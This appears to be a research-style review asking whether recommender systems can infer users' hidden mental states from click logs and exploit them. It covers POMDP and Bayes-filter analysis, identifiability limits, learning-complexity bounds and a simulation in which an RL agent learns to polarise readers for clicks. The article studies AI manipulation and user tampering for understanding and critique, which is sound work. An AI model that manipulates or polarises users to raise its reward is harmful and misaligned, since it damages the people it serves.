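# What recommender systems can infer about a user's mental state, and whether they can exploit it

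## What a recommender sees and what it does not

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show a person next from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. The items may be videos, posts, songs or products. Simple designs suggest items that similar users rated highly. Large platforms now run neural networks that use a person's past behaviour to predict what they will do with each candidate item.

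Recommender systems work from users' behaviour because that is what passes through a platform's servers. The servers hold no direct record of how a person feels, what they believe or how easily one more video would change either. These things still influence what people click on, so a system rewarded for clicks may come to depend on them. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, counts satisfaction and preference among the unobserved features that recommenders act on and change over time. Researchers disagree about whether a recommender can infer such features well enough to exploit them, for instance by changing a user's opinions to increase its later reward (user tampering). Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what these systems take as input and produce as output.

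### One user, one session

No company has published every step between a swipe and the next video. But the Russian social network VK has released a log, engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind have described YouTube's user model, and X has put much of its ranking code online. These sources are enough to follow an imaginary user, Mira, who opens a short-video app in bed at eleven at night.

A video app shows a user a football clip, which she watches for 40 seconds and likes. She swipes past a recipe after two seconds, then watches a clip about layoffs twice and opens the comments. Each time the app shows her an item, which is called an impression, it adds a row to its log. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the rows in the VK data. Each holds anonymous IDs for the user and the video, the context (feed or search, operating system, app), the seconds watched, and six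 yes-or-no fields: like, dislike, share, bookmark, a click on the author's profile, and comments opened. There is no field for a skip, so her swipe past the recipe is recorded as two seconds of watch time and a "no" in all six fields.

Explicit reactions are rare. The VK log covers ten million users over six months, with an average of about 4,100 impressions per user (heavy users pull the average up). On average, a user liked 117 of these and disliked one. So most of the information about taste has to come from watch time, which is ambiguous. The row for the layoffs clip would look the same whether Mira feared for her job, worked in human resources, or had left the phone playing while she brushed her teeth.

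Next, a sequence model turns the rows into a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the history. Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *TokenMinds*, describe the one that YouTube runs on all its traffic. Each past watch enters as four codes for the video's content plus a vector for details such as watch time and device. The input holds a few thousand recent watches, with the user's fifty latest search queries slotted in by time. A neural network with 370 million parameters processes the sequence and condenses it into 1,152 numbers. To train it, the engineers cut each history at some moment, hide the next 24 hours, and draw up to 15 of the videos v₁, v₂, … that the user went on to watch. In simplified form, training then minimises

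L = − Σᵢ log P(vᵢ | history),

which means that it raises the probability the model gives to what the person really watched. The engineers draw more often those videos that did well on YouTube's own signals of engagement and satisfaction. Nothing in this loss measures a mood or a belief. If Mira's mood gets into the 1,152 numbers, it gets in as a by-product, because it helps to predict tomorrow's watching or goes along with something that does. Disney+ does much the same on its home page: the model in *DRanker* (2026) takes in titles, device, time and length of engagement, and averages the results into one embedding per profile.

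The recommender then uses the embedding to choose the next item. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) describes the simplest version. Every item i has a vector eᵢ of the same length as the user embedding h. The item's score is the dot product h·eᵢ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), and the user gets the K items with the highest scores. YouTube uses its embedding both for this kind of retrieval and in larger ranking models. It recomputes the embedding about once a day, so any change in Mira since the last update must reach the ranker another way. For example, *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for optimising whole sessions, supplements the embedding with a short list of the latest items and the user's reactions to them.

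On X there is more machinery between the history and the screen. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the platform's 2025 code and found that it gathers some 1,700 candidate posts when a user opens the timeline. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each post, and a weighted sum of these is the post's base score. The documentation that X (2026) published with a newer release gives the formula as

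score = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ)

and lists the actions. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering on the post are among them, and so are blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 weights default to zero. X sets the real values elsewhere and does not publish them, so outsiders know which behaviour the system predicts and cannot tell which behaviour it rewards.

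### The hidden user state

The hidden user state is everything about Mira that governs her present and future responses but doesn't appear in the log. The log can hold more evidence about some parts of this state than others. A lasting trait, such as a taste for risk, can affect months of entries, while a mood may last an evening and affect only a few dozen rows. Beliefs about the world are hard to infer because people watch both videos they agree with and videos that infuriate them, and the log records both as watch time in the same field.

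*MTRec* (2025) models satisfaction as a "mental reward" that arises in the user after each item but that the recommender never receives. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a work of philosophy, says that behavioural signals correlate poorly with second-order desires, meaning what people want to want. For example, someone who watches forty clips in bed may wish she had watched none.

Susceptibility is a different sort of thing, and Mira could not report it even if she tried. It is a difference between two futures. Let Y be some later outcome, say the number of layoff videos she watches next week, or her guess at next year's unemployment rate. Her susceptibility to a recommendation a is

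τ(a) = E[Y | a shown] − E[Y | a not shown],

with everything else about her held the same. Only one of the two futures happens, so no log contains τ for one person at one moment. A platform can estimate averages by showing a to a random half of some group, and can then look for the kinds of history that go with a larger difference. Logs from ordinary operation are much weaker evidence, since they mix the effect of a recommendation with the reasons the system had for making it.

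Shani, Brafman and Heckerman (2002), in *An MDP-Based Recommender System*, built a shop recommender from purchase histories, which could not show how customers react to recommendations. They assumed that recommending an item multiplies the chance of its purchase by a constant α greater than 1, with the same α for every item and every history. This is a sensible way to start, but it means they assumed that customers who differ in what they are likely to buy are all equally susceptible to recommendations in the initial model.

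### The decision problem in symbols

Choosing items one after another for a person whose state is hidden is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lu and Yang (2016), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process for Recommender Systems*, write recommendation in this form. The main pieces are:

- S, the set of hidden states; s is the user's condition when an item appears.
- A, the set of actions, here the items the system can show.
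- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that item a moves the user from state s to state s′.
- Ω(o | s, a), the probability of observing reaction o (a skip, a like, 40 seconds) when a user in state s gets item a.
- R(s, a), the reward, such as a click, a minute of watch time or a sale.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

The aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0 only the next click counts. With γ = 0.99 a click a hundred items from now still counts for more than a third of a click now, so showing a less attractive item first can increase the expected total. In a harmless example from Shani and colleagues, a shop may do better to recommend a video camera than a VCR that is more likely to sell, because camera buyers come back for accessories. The recommender's influence on the user is represented by the transition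 term T. If T did not depend on a, a recommender could still exploit moods and beliefs, but it could not cause them.

Since s is hidden, the policy has to work from a state estimate b(s), a probability for each possible state given the history. (The literature calls this a "belief state"; it has nothing to do with what the user believes.) After reaction o to item a, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

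b′(s′) ∝ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · Ω(o | s, a) · b(s).

Suppose one user in five is restless at this hour, and restless users skip a given clip with probability 0.8, while other users skip it with probability 0.4. If Mira's mood does not change, her first skip raises the probability that she is restless from 0.2 to 0.33. A second consecutive skip raises it to 0.5, and a fourth to 0.8. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) analyses a model of this kind, in which the hidden state is the user's type, every like updates the estimate, and a single dislike ends the session.

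On a real platform nobody knows T or Ω, so engineers use a learned vector in place of the state estimate. Lu and Yang themselves join a vector of the user's estimated interests to a vector of the item's features and use the result as the belief state. *RecoMind* treats the embedding and the recent items as the state itself, as if nothing were hidden. This assumption makes the problem easier to solve but leaves open how much of Mira's condition the vector captures.

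Reinforcement learning methods find a policy by trial and error from rewards. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward expected from showing a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Each new experience moves the estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Policy-gradient training adjusts the policy's parameters directly to make actions followed by high reward more probable. Tabular learning keeps a separate cell for every pair of state and action. With 1,000 products and a state that consists of the last three purchases, there are a billion states. Shani and colleagues computed a policy only for sequences that occurred in their data. Function approximation replaces the table with a model, usually a neural network, whose parameters all states and users share, so an update from one person's session changes the predictions for everybody else.

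A ranker like X's, which adds up predicted engagement, does not plan ahead in this way, but long-term incentives may still shape it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that companies repeatedly retrain and tune such systems, and that this process might favour whatever strategy raises profit in the long run.

### Information, encoding and use

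Arguments about recommenders and mental states often conflate three claims. The first is that the data contain information about a user's mental state, because people in different states leave statistically different histories. This claim is about people and logs, so it could be true even if no recommender existed.

Another claim is that the embedding encodes the state, meaning that the difference survives compression into a list of numbers. An embedding computed from Mira's log cannot contain more information about her than the log does, and may contain far less. Researchers check with a probe, a simple model trained to predict an attribute from people's embeddings. They train it on people whose answer they know from another source, such as a questionnaire, and then score it on other people. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative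 one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For scale, when Poslavsky and colleagues tried simple recommenders on part of the VK data, random choice scored 0.50 and the best method scored 0.60 on weeks later than those it was trained on. AUROC does not account for how common the attribute is. If one user in a hundred has a condition, a probe can score 0.8 and most of the users it flags will still not have it.

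The remaining claim is that the policy uses the state in a way that harms the user. This requires that the system show different items because of the state and that the user end up worse off as a result. A successful probe does not establish this, because the ranker may not use the information the probe detects. In X's released code, for example, Bekavac and Mayer found an optional label for each post's political leaning and an optional log of how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer received. Anyone with those counts could guess at a viewer's politics, but no filter or ranking step in the released code uses the label.

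A recommender can exploit a user's mental state even if a probe finds no representation of that state. Suppose alarming clips hold people longer than usual after a run of quick skips near midnight. Training can pick up that regularity, and the ranker will then serve alarming clips after such runs, even though no engineer defined restlessness and no part of the network represents it. This is implicit exploitation, in which the policy takes advantage of a hidden user state without any component built to represent it. Serving the same clickbait to everyone may do a lot of harm, but it is different because it requires no inference about any user.

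### Manipulation without intent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the usual contrast between manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, and rational persuasion, which uses honest argument that the target can endorse. A recommender could manipulate Mira into losing sleep without anyone at the company wanting her to, even though the word "manipulation" suggests a manipulator with a purpose. Carroll and colleagues split manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if changing the user raises the system's reward in training. The system may still not act on that incentive, because of thin data, low capacity or poor training. By "intent" they mean that the system acts on the incentive reliably, through something that can be described as planning, without implying that it has a mind.

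Harm is the hardest of the four to define because it requires a comparison. Mira as she would be without the recommender is a better baseline than her earlier self, since people change anyway, often for the better. But someone then has to decide whether "without" means a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all.

Other definitions do not require intent. On the "indifference" view in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), influence is manipulative when it aims to be effective and the aim of revealing reasons does not explain it. A "watch next" prompt that engineers tuned for watch time fits this definition, but so does most advertising, so the definition may be too broad. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, but only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The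 European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which are non-binding, as Radel-Cormann notes in *Prohibited AI practices* (2025), extend the ban to systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". They cite Carroll and colleagues on how a system might learn to manipulate from its training data. Incidental manipulation falls outside this part of the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions.

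These definitions leave two factual questions open. The first is whether a recommender can infer the hidden state from rows like Mira's well enough for the inference to be useful. The second is whether replacing the table with a neural network helps by pooling evidence from millions of users, or hinders by blurring the small differences between actions that an exploiting policy would have to detect.

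## How much a history of clicks can reveal in theory

With a perfect model of how users in each hidden state react and how the states change, a recommender could estimate a user's state from any history by repeating the Bayes' rule update from the previous section. This procedure is called a Bayes filter. After each reaction, it updates the estimate, then adjusts it for how the user may change before the next item. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, call the two resulting estimates the posterior and the predictive belief. No real platform has a perfect model, but the filter shows how much a history could reveal at best.

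### A rare trait and a weak signal

If the hidden state is a lasting trait, the second calculation changes nothing and the first becomes simple addition. Take the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P(susceptible) / P(not susceptible). Each reaction o adds

ln [P(o | susceptible) / P(o | not susceptible)].

Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and click on provocative items with probability 0.30, while everyone else clicks with probability 0.20. Each provocative item a user clicks then adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405 to the log-odds that the user is susceptible, and each one they don't click subtracts 0.134. For a susceptible user, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134, or about 0.028 nats per item (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). This multiplies the odds by only 1.03.

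The log-odds start at ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. Reaching even odds takes about 3.89 / 0.028 = 138 provocative items, and reaching 90% confidence takes about 216. In the VK log, the average user saw about 22 items a day. If one in ten were provocative, the recommender would need about two months to reach even odds and just over three to reach 90% confidence.

But a recommender that maximizes clicks can act on less than 90% confidence. Suppose that exploiting a susceptible user gains 10 clicks and that trying it on anyone else loses 0.5. If p is the probability that the user is susceptible, acting increases expected clicks when 10p > 0.5(1 − p), or when p is above 4.8%. The estimate reaches that threshold after about 32 items, or two weeks at the same rate. If a mistake lost 5 clicks instead, the threshold would be 33%, and reaching it would take about 114 items.

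These are all average-drift estimates, which divide the distance by the average step as if every susceptible user supplied exactly the average amount of evidence. Real click counts are noisy. After 32 provocative items, a user must have clicked at least ten to be over the 4.8% threshold. About half of the susceptible users do this, as do 9% of the others. Among 1,000 people, that makes 10 susceptible users and 88 others. A system that acts on all 98 is wrong about nine out of ten of them and still gains about 10 × 10 − 88 × 0.5 = 56 clicks. So exploitation can increase clicks well before the recommender could diagnose anybody, and most of the people it targets may not have the trait.

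The result also depends on how much susceptible users' clicking differs from other users'. If susceptible users clicked with probability 0.22 instead of 0.30, each item would provide about 1/23 as much evidence, and reaching the 4.8% threshold would take about 730 items. A mood may also end before the recommender has enough evidence to reach the threshold. If a mood lasts for 20 items and has the original effect on clicking, those items provide 0.56 nats of evidence on average, which raises the estimate from 2% to about 3.5%. A recommender needs a stronger signal to exploit a passing mood. If the mood raised the click probability to 0.50, about four items would be enough to reach the threshold.

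### Why the summary need not name the state

In this example, the recommender can discard everything in the history except how many provocative items the user saw and how many of those the user clicked, because any two histories with the same counts give the same estimate. *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability* (François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues, 2017) defines a summary φ(H) of a history H as sufficient when P(s | H) = P(s | φ(H)) for every hidden state s.

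This definition still refers to the hidden state, but *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines an "information state" without it. An information state is a summary of the history that predicts both the expected reward of each action and the summary's own next value as well as the full history does. If the system updates the summary one step at a time, predicting the user's next reaction is enough to meet the second condition. The best policy that uses such a summary achieves the same expected reward as the best policy that uses the full history. A recommender's rewards are usually clicks and watch time, which are in the log, so a summary that predicts reactions to every possible item meets both conditions.

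Predictive state representations take this idea furthest by building the state entirely out of predictions. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) starts from "tests", which are sequences of actions and reactions such as "show a provocative item, get a click". The prediction for a test is the probability of those reactions if the system takes those actions. The model keeps up-to-date predictions for a few core tests and computes every other prediction as a weighted sum of them.

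In the worked example two core tests are enough: a click on the next provocative item, and no click on it. If b is the probability that the user is susceptible, the prediction for a click is 0.20 + 0.10b. The chance of two clicks in a row is then

0.44 · P(click) − 0.06 · P(no click),

whatever b is. A system that stores a click probability of 0.25 for a user has therefore stored "even odds of being susceptible" in different units, though nobody gave it a concept of susceptibility. This holds in general. In *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021), the predictive state equals the state estimate multiplied by a fixed matrix. A POMDP with k hidden states never needs more than k core tests, as Singh and colleagues prove. They also cite a process that three core tests describe perfectly and that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce, so good predictions do not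 imply that there is a tidy list of mental states behind them.

Sometimes the system can do without even a running prediction. Meshram, Gopalan and Manjunath (2016), in *Optimal Recommendation to Users that React*, treat a user's interest in each item, for example a song, as one arm of a restless bandit. A bandit is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, and it is "restless" if the options change even while nobody chooses them. In their model interest is either high or low, and the recommender never observes it. A recommendation always pushes interest to low, and each step of rest restores it with probability q. A user with high interest always responds, and one with low interest responds with probability ρ. Let λ be the reward per step for leaving the song out. The best policy is then to wait k steps between recommendations, where k maximises

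[λk + 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − q)ᵏ] / (k + 1).

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the best wait is seven steps. In this simplest form of implicit exploitation, the system contains a timer but no estimate of the user's interest, and the timer exploits the hidden state as well as any policy could.

The recommender can also learn the timer from yes-or-no responses. Meshram and colleagues' algorithm draws plausible values of q and ρ, waits for the time that would be best if those values were correct, observes one response and updates its estimates by Bayes' rule. They prove an upper bound on the reward it loses while learning. The model is very stylised, since every item has its own independent state and interest always collapses after a recommendation, so it fits boredom with a song better than a change of opinion.

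### The price of an imperfect summary

Real embeddings are not exactly sufficient statistics for choosing the best actions. Lu and Yang describe their learned vectors this way, but the theorem behind that description applies to the exact Bayesian estimate, and nothing guarantees that vectors from a rating model share the property.

François-Lavet and colleagues measure how far a summary falls short. They call it ε-sufficient if, for every history H,

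Σₛ | P(s | φ(H)) − P(s | H) | ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.01 and two hidden states, for instance, the summary may put the probability of susceptibility at 4.5% when the full history implies 5%. They then consider a system that has unlimited data and learns the best policy it can on top of the summary. Compared with the best policy on the full history, its loss of long-term reward is at most

2ε · r_max / (1 − γ)³,

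where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, apply this bound to recommenders that summarise a history with a recurrent neural network. To see whether the bound is of any use, compare it with r_max / (1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn. With r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Discount factor γ | Bound on the loss | Most any policy could earn | Bound as a multiple of that maximum |
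| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |

At γ = 0.5, where items beyond the next few hardly count, a 1% error in the summary causes a loss of at most 8% of the maximum. At 0.9 and 0.99, the bound for the same error exceeds the largest possible loss, so it gives no information. In general, the bound is informative only if the error ε is below (1 − γ)²/2. Mladenov and colleagues put the effective horizon of a recommender's influence at up to 10,000 or 100,000 interactions. A horizon of 10,000 corresponds to γ = 0.9999, for which ε would have to be below five billionths.

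A slightly imperfect summary could still perform well over long horizons, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible POMDP, and the same errors may cause much less loss with real users. Sinha and Mahajan present a later bound that grows more slowly with the horizon. If the summary predicts rewards exactly and its own next value to within 0.01 (using the same sum of absolute differences), the loss is at most about 9% of the maximum at γ = 0.9 and 99% at γ = 0.99. The two bounds measure different errors, so they are not directly comparable, but this one also becomes nearly uninformative at around a hundred steps. In practice, performance depends heavily on whether the error in estimated values is larger than the action advantage, which Mladenov and colleagues expect to be small in recommendation.

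A more detailed summary reduces this kind of error but increases the error that comes from having limited data. A system that remembers a user's last ten yes-or-no reactions has 1,024 possible summaries and, with only two actions to choose from, 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies. When data are limited, some of these policies will look good by luck. François-Lavet and colleagues find that a cruder summary can therefore perform better when data are scarce.

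### Same log, different motives

So far we have assumed that the recommender has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. In reality it has to learn this from the log, and some things cannot be learned from the log, however long it is. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always lead to different distributions of data.

Motives often fail this test. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly picks among options, notices how each choice turns out and gradually favours the better ones. An observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Some people misperceive outcomes, registering a good one as good with probability u and a bad one as good with probability v. Suppose two channels satisfy a viewer 60% and 40% of the time, and the viewer remembers all of the satisfying videos as good, but also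 half of the disappointing ones (u = 1, v = 0.5). To this viewer, the channels will seem to satisfy 80% and 70% of the time. The viewer's choices will have the same distribution as those of someone who perceives outcomes accurately and whose channels really do satisfy 80% and 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can distinguish these two viewers better than guessing, however many choices it uses.

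Separating a person's lasting tastes from their passing circumstances poses a similar problem. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) considers models that split a user's representation into a stable part and a part that varies with the situation. If any invertible matrix mixes the two parts and the output layer undoes the mixing, the new model assigns the same probability to every possible log. Wang, Gong and colleagues call this "preference entanglement", and more data cannot remove it. They restore identifiability by restricting the mathematical form of the model, and their method ranked items better than thirteen alternatives on three datasets. But the guarantee depends on the restrictions being correct, which an engineer cannot check directly from the log.

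These results limit what an analyst can conclude about a person much more than they limit exploitation. The entangled models make identical predictions, so policies that rely on different ones will show the same items. If a clear-sighted viewer and a forgetful one would also respond the same way to every future recommendation, a system optimized only for watch time will do just as well without telling them apart.

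### Predicting behaviour under a new policy

An exploiting system faces a more serious obstacle when two explanations fit the log equally well but imply different outcomes under a different policy. Suppose a platform has shown alarming clips only to habitual late-night users. In the log, these users stay for 50 minutes and everyone else stays for 30. Alarming clips might keep anybody 20 minutes longer, or they might have no effect and late-night users might stay for 50 minutes whatever they see. A model based on either explanation could predict tomorrow's log perfectly, as long as the platform keeps its policy. If the platform started showing alarming clips to everyone, the other users would stay for 50 minutes under the first explanation and 30 under the second.

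A predictive state representation needs predictions for every sequence of actions, including those that the platform has never tried. The YouTube model described earlier learns from viewing under YouTube's existing recommendations, so it has no data on untried sequences. Sinha and Mahajan point out a related weakness in Q-learning. When it works from an imperfect summary of the history, the values it converges to depend on the policy that collected the data. With a fully observed state, it converges to the same values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

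Showing alarming clips to a random half of users would soon separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues show how variation in recommendations matters. They prove that, under several conditions, a model that fits the log well must also have nearly the right hidden-state dynamics. One condition is that after every observation the old policy chose every action with at least some probability π_min. Part of their bound on the error grows in proportion to 1/π_min. If a fair coin decides between two kinds of item, 1/π_min is 2. With a million videos it is at least a million, even if the platform chooses at random. Real platforms choose far from randomly, and their choices depend on a user's whole history. For the case with no more hidden states than kinds of observation, the result assumes a policy that depends only on the latest observation.

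Deliberate tests can also expose some biases that passive observation might miss. In a test described by Biechy and colleagues, the observer makes one option fail several times in a row. A clear-sighted person gives up on it, while a person with strong confirmation bias, who explains away bad outcomes when already confident, keeps choosing it. If the person was confident enough to begin with, enough failures allow the observer to tell the two types apart from a single later choice, with an arbitrarily small chance of error. The test can't detect a fixed misperception in someone who always recognises bad outcomes as bad, because they see a run of failures just as anyone else would. Nobody has yet shown whether passive observation could identify confirmation bias. Biechy and colleagues propose such tests to help AI systems avoid reinforcing people's errors, but a recommender could use the same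 test to find people who will keep watching a disappointing channel.

Engineers who can't run experiments usually make assumptions instead. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) concedes that ordinary logs can't identify its target, which is how a user would react to an item if the system chose to show it. It estimates this reaction anyway, on the grounds that recommendation would otherwise be impossible. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) report that a single undated snapshot of users' ratings is enough to separate people's own preferences from those the recommender produced. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because their method assumes a particular form for the recommender's influence. If that form is wrong, the method will still output a set of "intrinsic" preferences, and the snapshot alone may give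 no sign of the error.

### How hard it is to learn a good policy

Even a system that is free to experiment may need an impossible amount of data. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the worst case with a combination lock. The lock has two hidden states, good and bad, which produce identical observations until the last step. It starts in the good state. Each step has one correct action, and any other action moves the lock permanently to the bad state. The agent is rewarded only at the end, if the lock is still in the good state. Since nothing before then shows whether an action was correct, the agent has to try whole sequences. If changing someone's mind took ten clips in exactly the right order, with 20 candidates at each step and no sign of progress, there would be about ten trillion sequences to try.

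Computing the best policy is also hard, even with a complete and correct model of the user. Over a fixed number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. If the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable in general, which means no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

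These are worst cases, and people are rarely like combination locks. Someone who is being drawn into a topic usually clicks on more of it as it happens. Liu and colleagues formalize this with their "weakly revealing" condition. It uses a matrix of the probability of each observation in each hidden state, with one column per state, and requires the matrix's smallest singular value to be at least some α > 0. Any two different mixtures of hidden states then produce different distributions of observations, and α measures how different they are. In the worked example, with click probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, α is about 0.09. With 0.22 and 0.20, it is about 0.017.

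Under this condition, a near-optimal policy can provably be learned, and the data required grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions, observations and steps, and with 1/α. The learning algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, and acts on whichever of these predicts the most reward. Some growth with 1/α is unavoidable, so fainter signals require more data. The result limits the amount of data needed but not the computing time, and the algorithm is far too slow to run on problems of realistic size.

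If there are more hidden states than kinds of reaction, which is likely when the reactions are "click" and "no click", a single reaction cannot satisfy the condition, but a sequence of m reactions can. The amount of data needed may then grow like the number of actions to the power m − 1, and Liu and colleagues prove that for some problems no algorithm avoids this. With 1,000 items and sequences of three reactions, that is a million trials. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) discusses a closely related condition that helps with computation. If observations are informative enough, a wrong starting estimate gradually stops affecting the filter, so a planner can use only recent history and find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

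Learning also becomes easier if the platform sometimes finds out the user's hidden type or state. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) studies users, or other environments, with a fixed hidden type. The number of sessions needed can grow exponentially with the number of types, but efficient learning is possible if the system learns each user's true type after the session. In *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), the agent can take an action that reveals the hidden state, which also reduces the data requirement to a polynomial. A survey could reveal satisfaction in either way, after a session or as an action the system chooses, to the extent that people answer accurately. Surveys would work less well for susceptibility, which people cannot observe in themselves.

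The hardness results also concern near-optimal policies, but a system doesn't need one to exploit users. The rule that gained 56 clicks from 1,000 users counts clicks on 32 items and compares the total with a threshold. A system could find this rule by trying a few dozen thresholds, without searching through sequences of recommendations.

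## Simulations with table-based learners

The rule that gained 56 clicks in the last section was calculated by assuming everyone's click rates were known. A real recommender would have to find such a rule by trial and error. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) contains the first published demonstration of a learning agent doing this. The agent, which used tabular learning, learned to polarise simulated readers because polarised readers clicked more.

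### A hidden variable in the causal diagram

Evans and Kasirzadeh begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh use θ to stand for the user's preferences, opinions and interests, which affect what the user does next but are not in the record.

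They then draw a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how an agent's decisions affect other variables and, through them, its rewards. At each step t there is a recorded state Sₜ (recent recommendations and clicks), a recommendation Aₜ, a reward Rₜ and the unrecorded θₜ. An arrow runs from θₜ to Sₜ₊₁, because preferences affect clicks. Another runs from Aₜ to θₜ₊₁, because what people read changes what they want. Together they create the path

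Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁,

along which a recommendation can raise later reward by changing the person. If some change to θ would in fact raise expected reward, the agent has an "instrumental goal" to influence θ. The term describes the diagram and the rewards, and implies nothing about what the agent wants. Two definitions follow:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to influence θ at some step.
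- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if there is a state in which its learned policy π picks a different item from π′, the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on θ.

Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that any commercially viable recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning will almost unavoidably be able to learn tampering. To plan ahead, the system needs users' reactions in its recorded state, so its designers can't remove the arrow from θ to S. Known remedies for a related problem, in which an agent tampers with its own reward function, work only when there is no such arrow. A company could stop rewarding engagement, which Evans and Kasirzadeh think is commercially unrealistic, or stop the system from planning ahead, which would defeat the purpose of using reinforcement learning.

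This argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how large it is. Tampering counts as learnable even if it would gain one click in a million. The definition of "exploits" is also broad. A difference in one state is enough to meet it, and two runs of a noisy training process will usually differ in some state even if nothing about the world has changed. The definition also covers influence that few people would object to, as in the paper's example of a recommender that shows posts about a singer to people with no interest in her because some of them will become fans.

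### Thirty political posts

In the simulation, the agent shows a reader 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.999. θ is a list of three numbers, the reader's probabilities of clicking on a post from each source. There are five types of reader:

| Reader | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
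| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing reader sees a right-wing post, the simulator multiplies the reader's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, capping the probability at 0.75. Right-wing readers react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists never change. Evans and Kasirzadeh took the idea from research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they call their version a significant simplification.

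It is easy to work out what polarisation is worth here. For a strong-left reader, a right-wing post costs 0.3 expected clicks immediately, because the reader clicks on it with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. But it also raises the probability for every later left-wing post by about 0.022. If the other 29 posts are left-wing, that adds 0.64 clicks. If the agent knew the reader's type from the start, showed some right-wing posts and then only left-wing ones, the expected totals would be roughly:

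| Right-wing posts shown first | Later click probability for left-wing posts | Expected clicks in 30 posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 14.6 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 12.7 |

The agent does not know the reader's type. It sees six counts: how many posts it has shown from each source, and how many of those the reader has clicked. Each training session starts with a reader of a random type. After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each type and plotted how often it chose each source at each step.

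With left-wing readers, the agent spends roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing posts, which these readers rarely click. In the second half it shows left-wing posts, which they now click more often. With right-wing readers it does the reverse. It cannot polarise centrists, and shows them a mix of posts in proportion to their initial preferences.

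Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude from these plots that the agent exploits tampering. They don't report training π′, the comparison policy in their definition, but the inference is reasonable. The agent shows a long run of right-wing posts to readers who click on one in ten of them, which would be hard to explain if the posts had no effect on later clicks.

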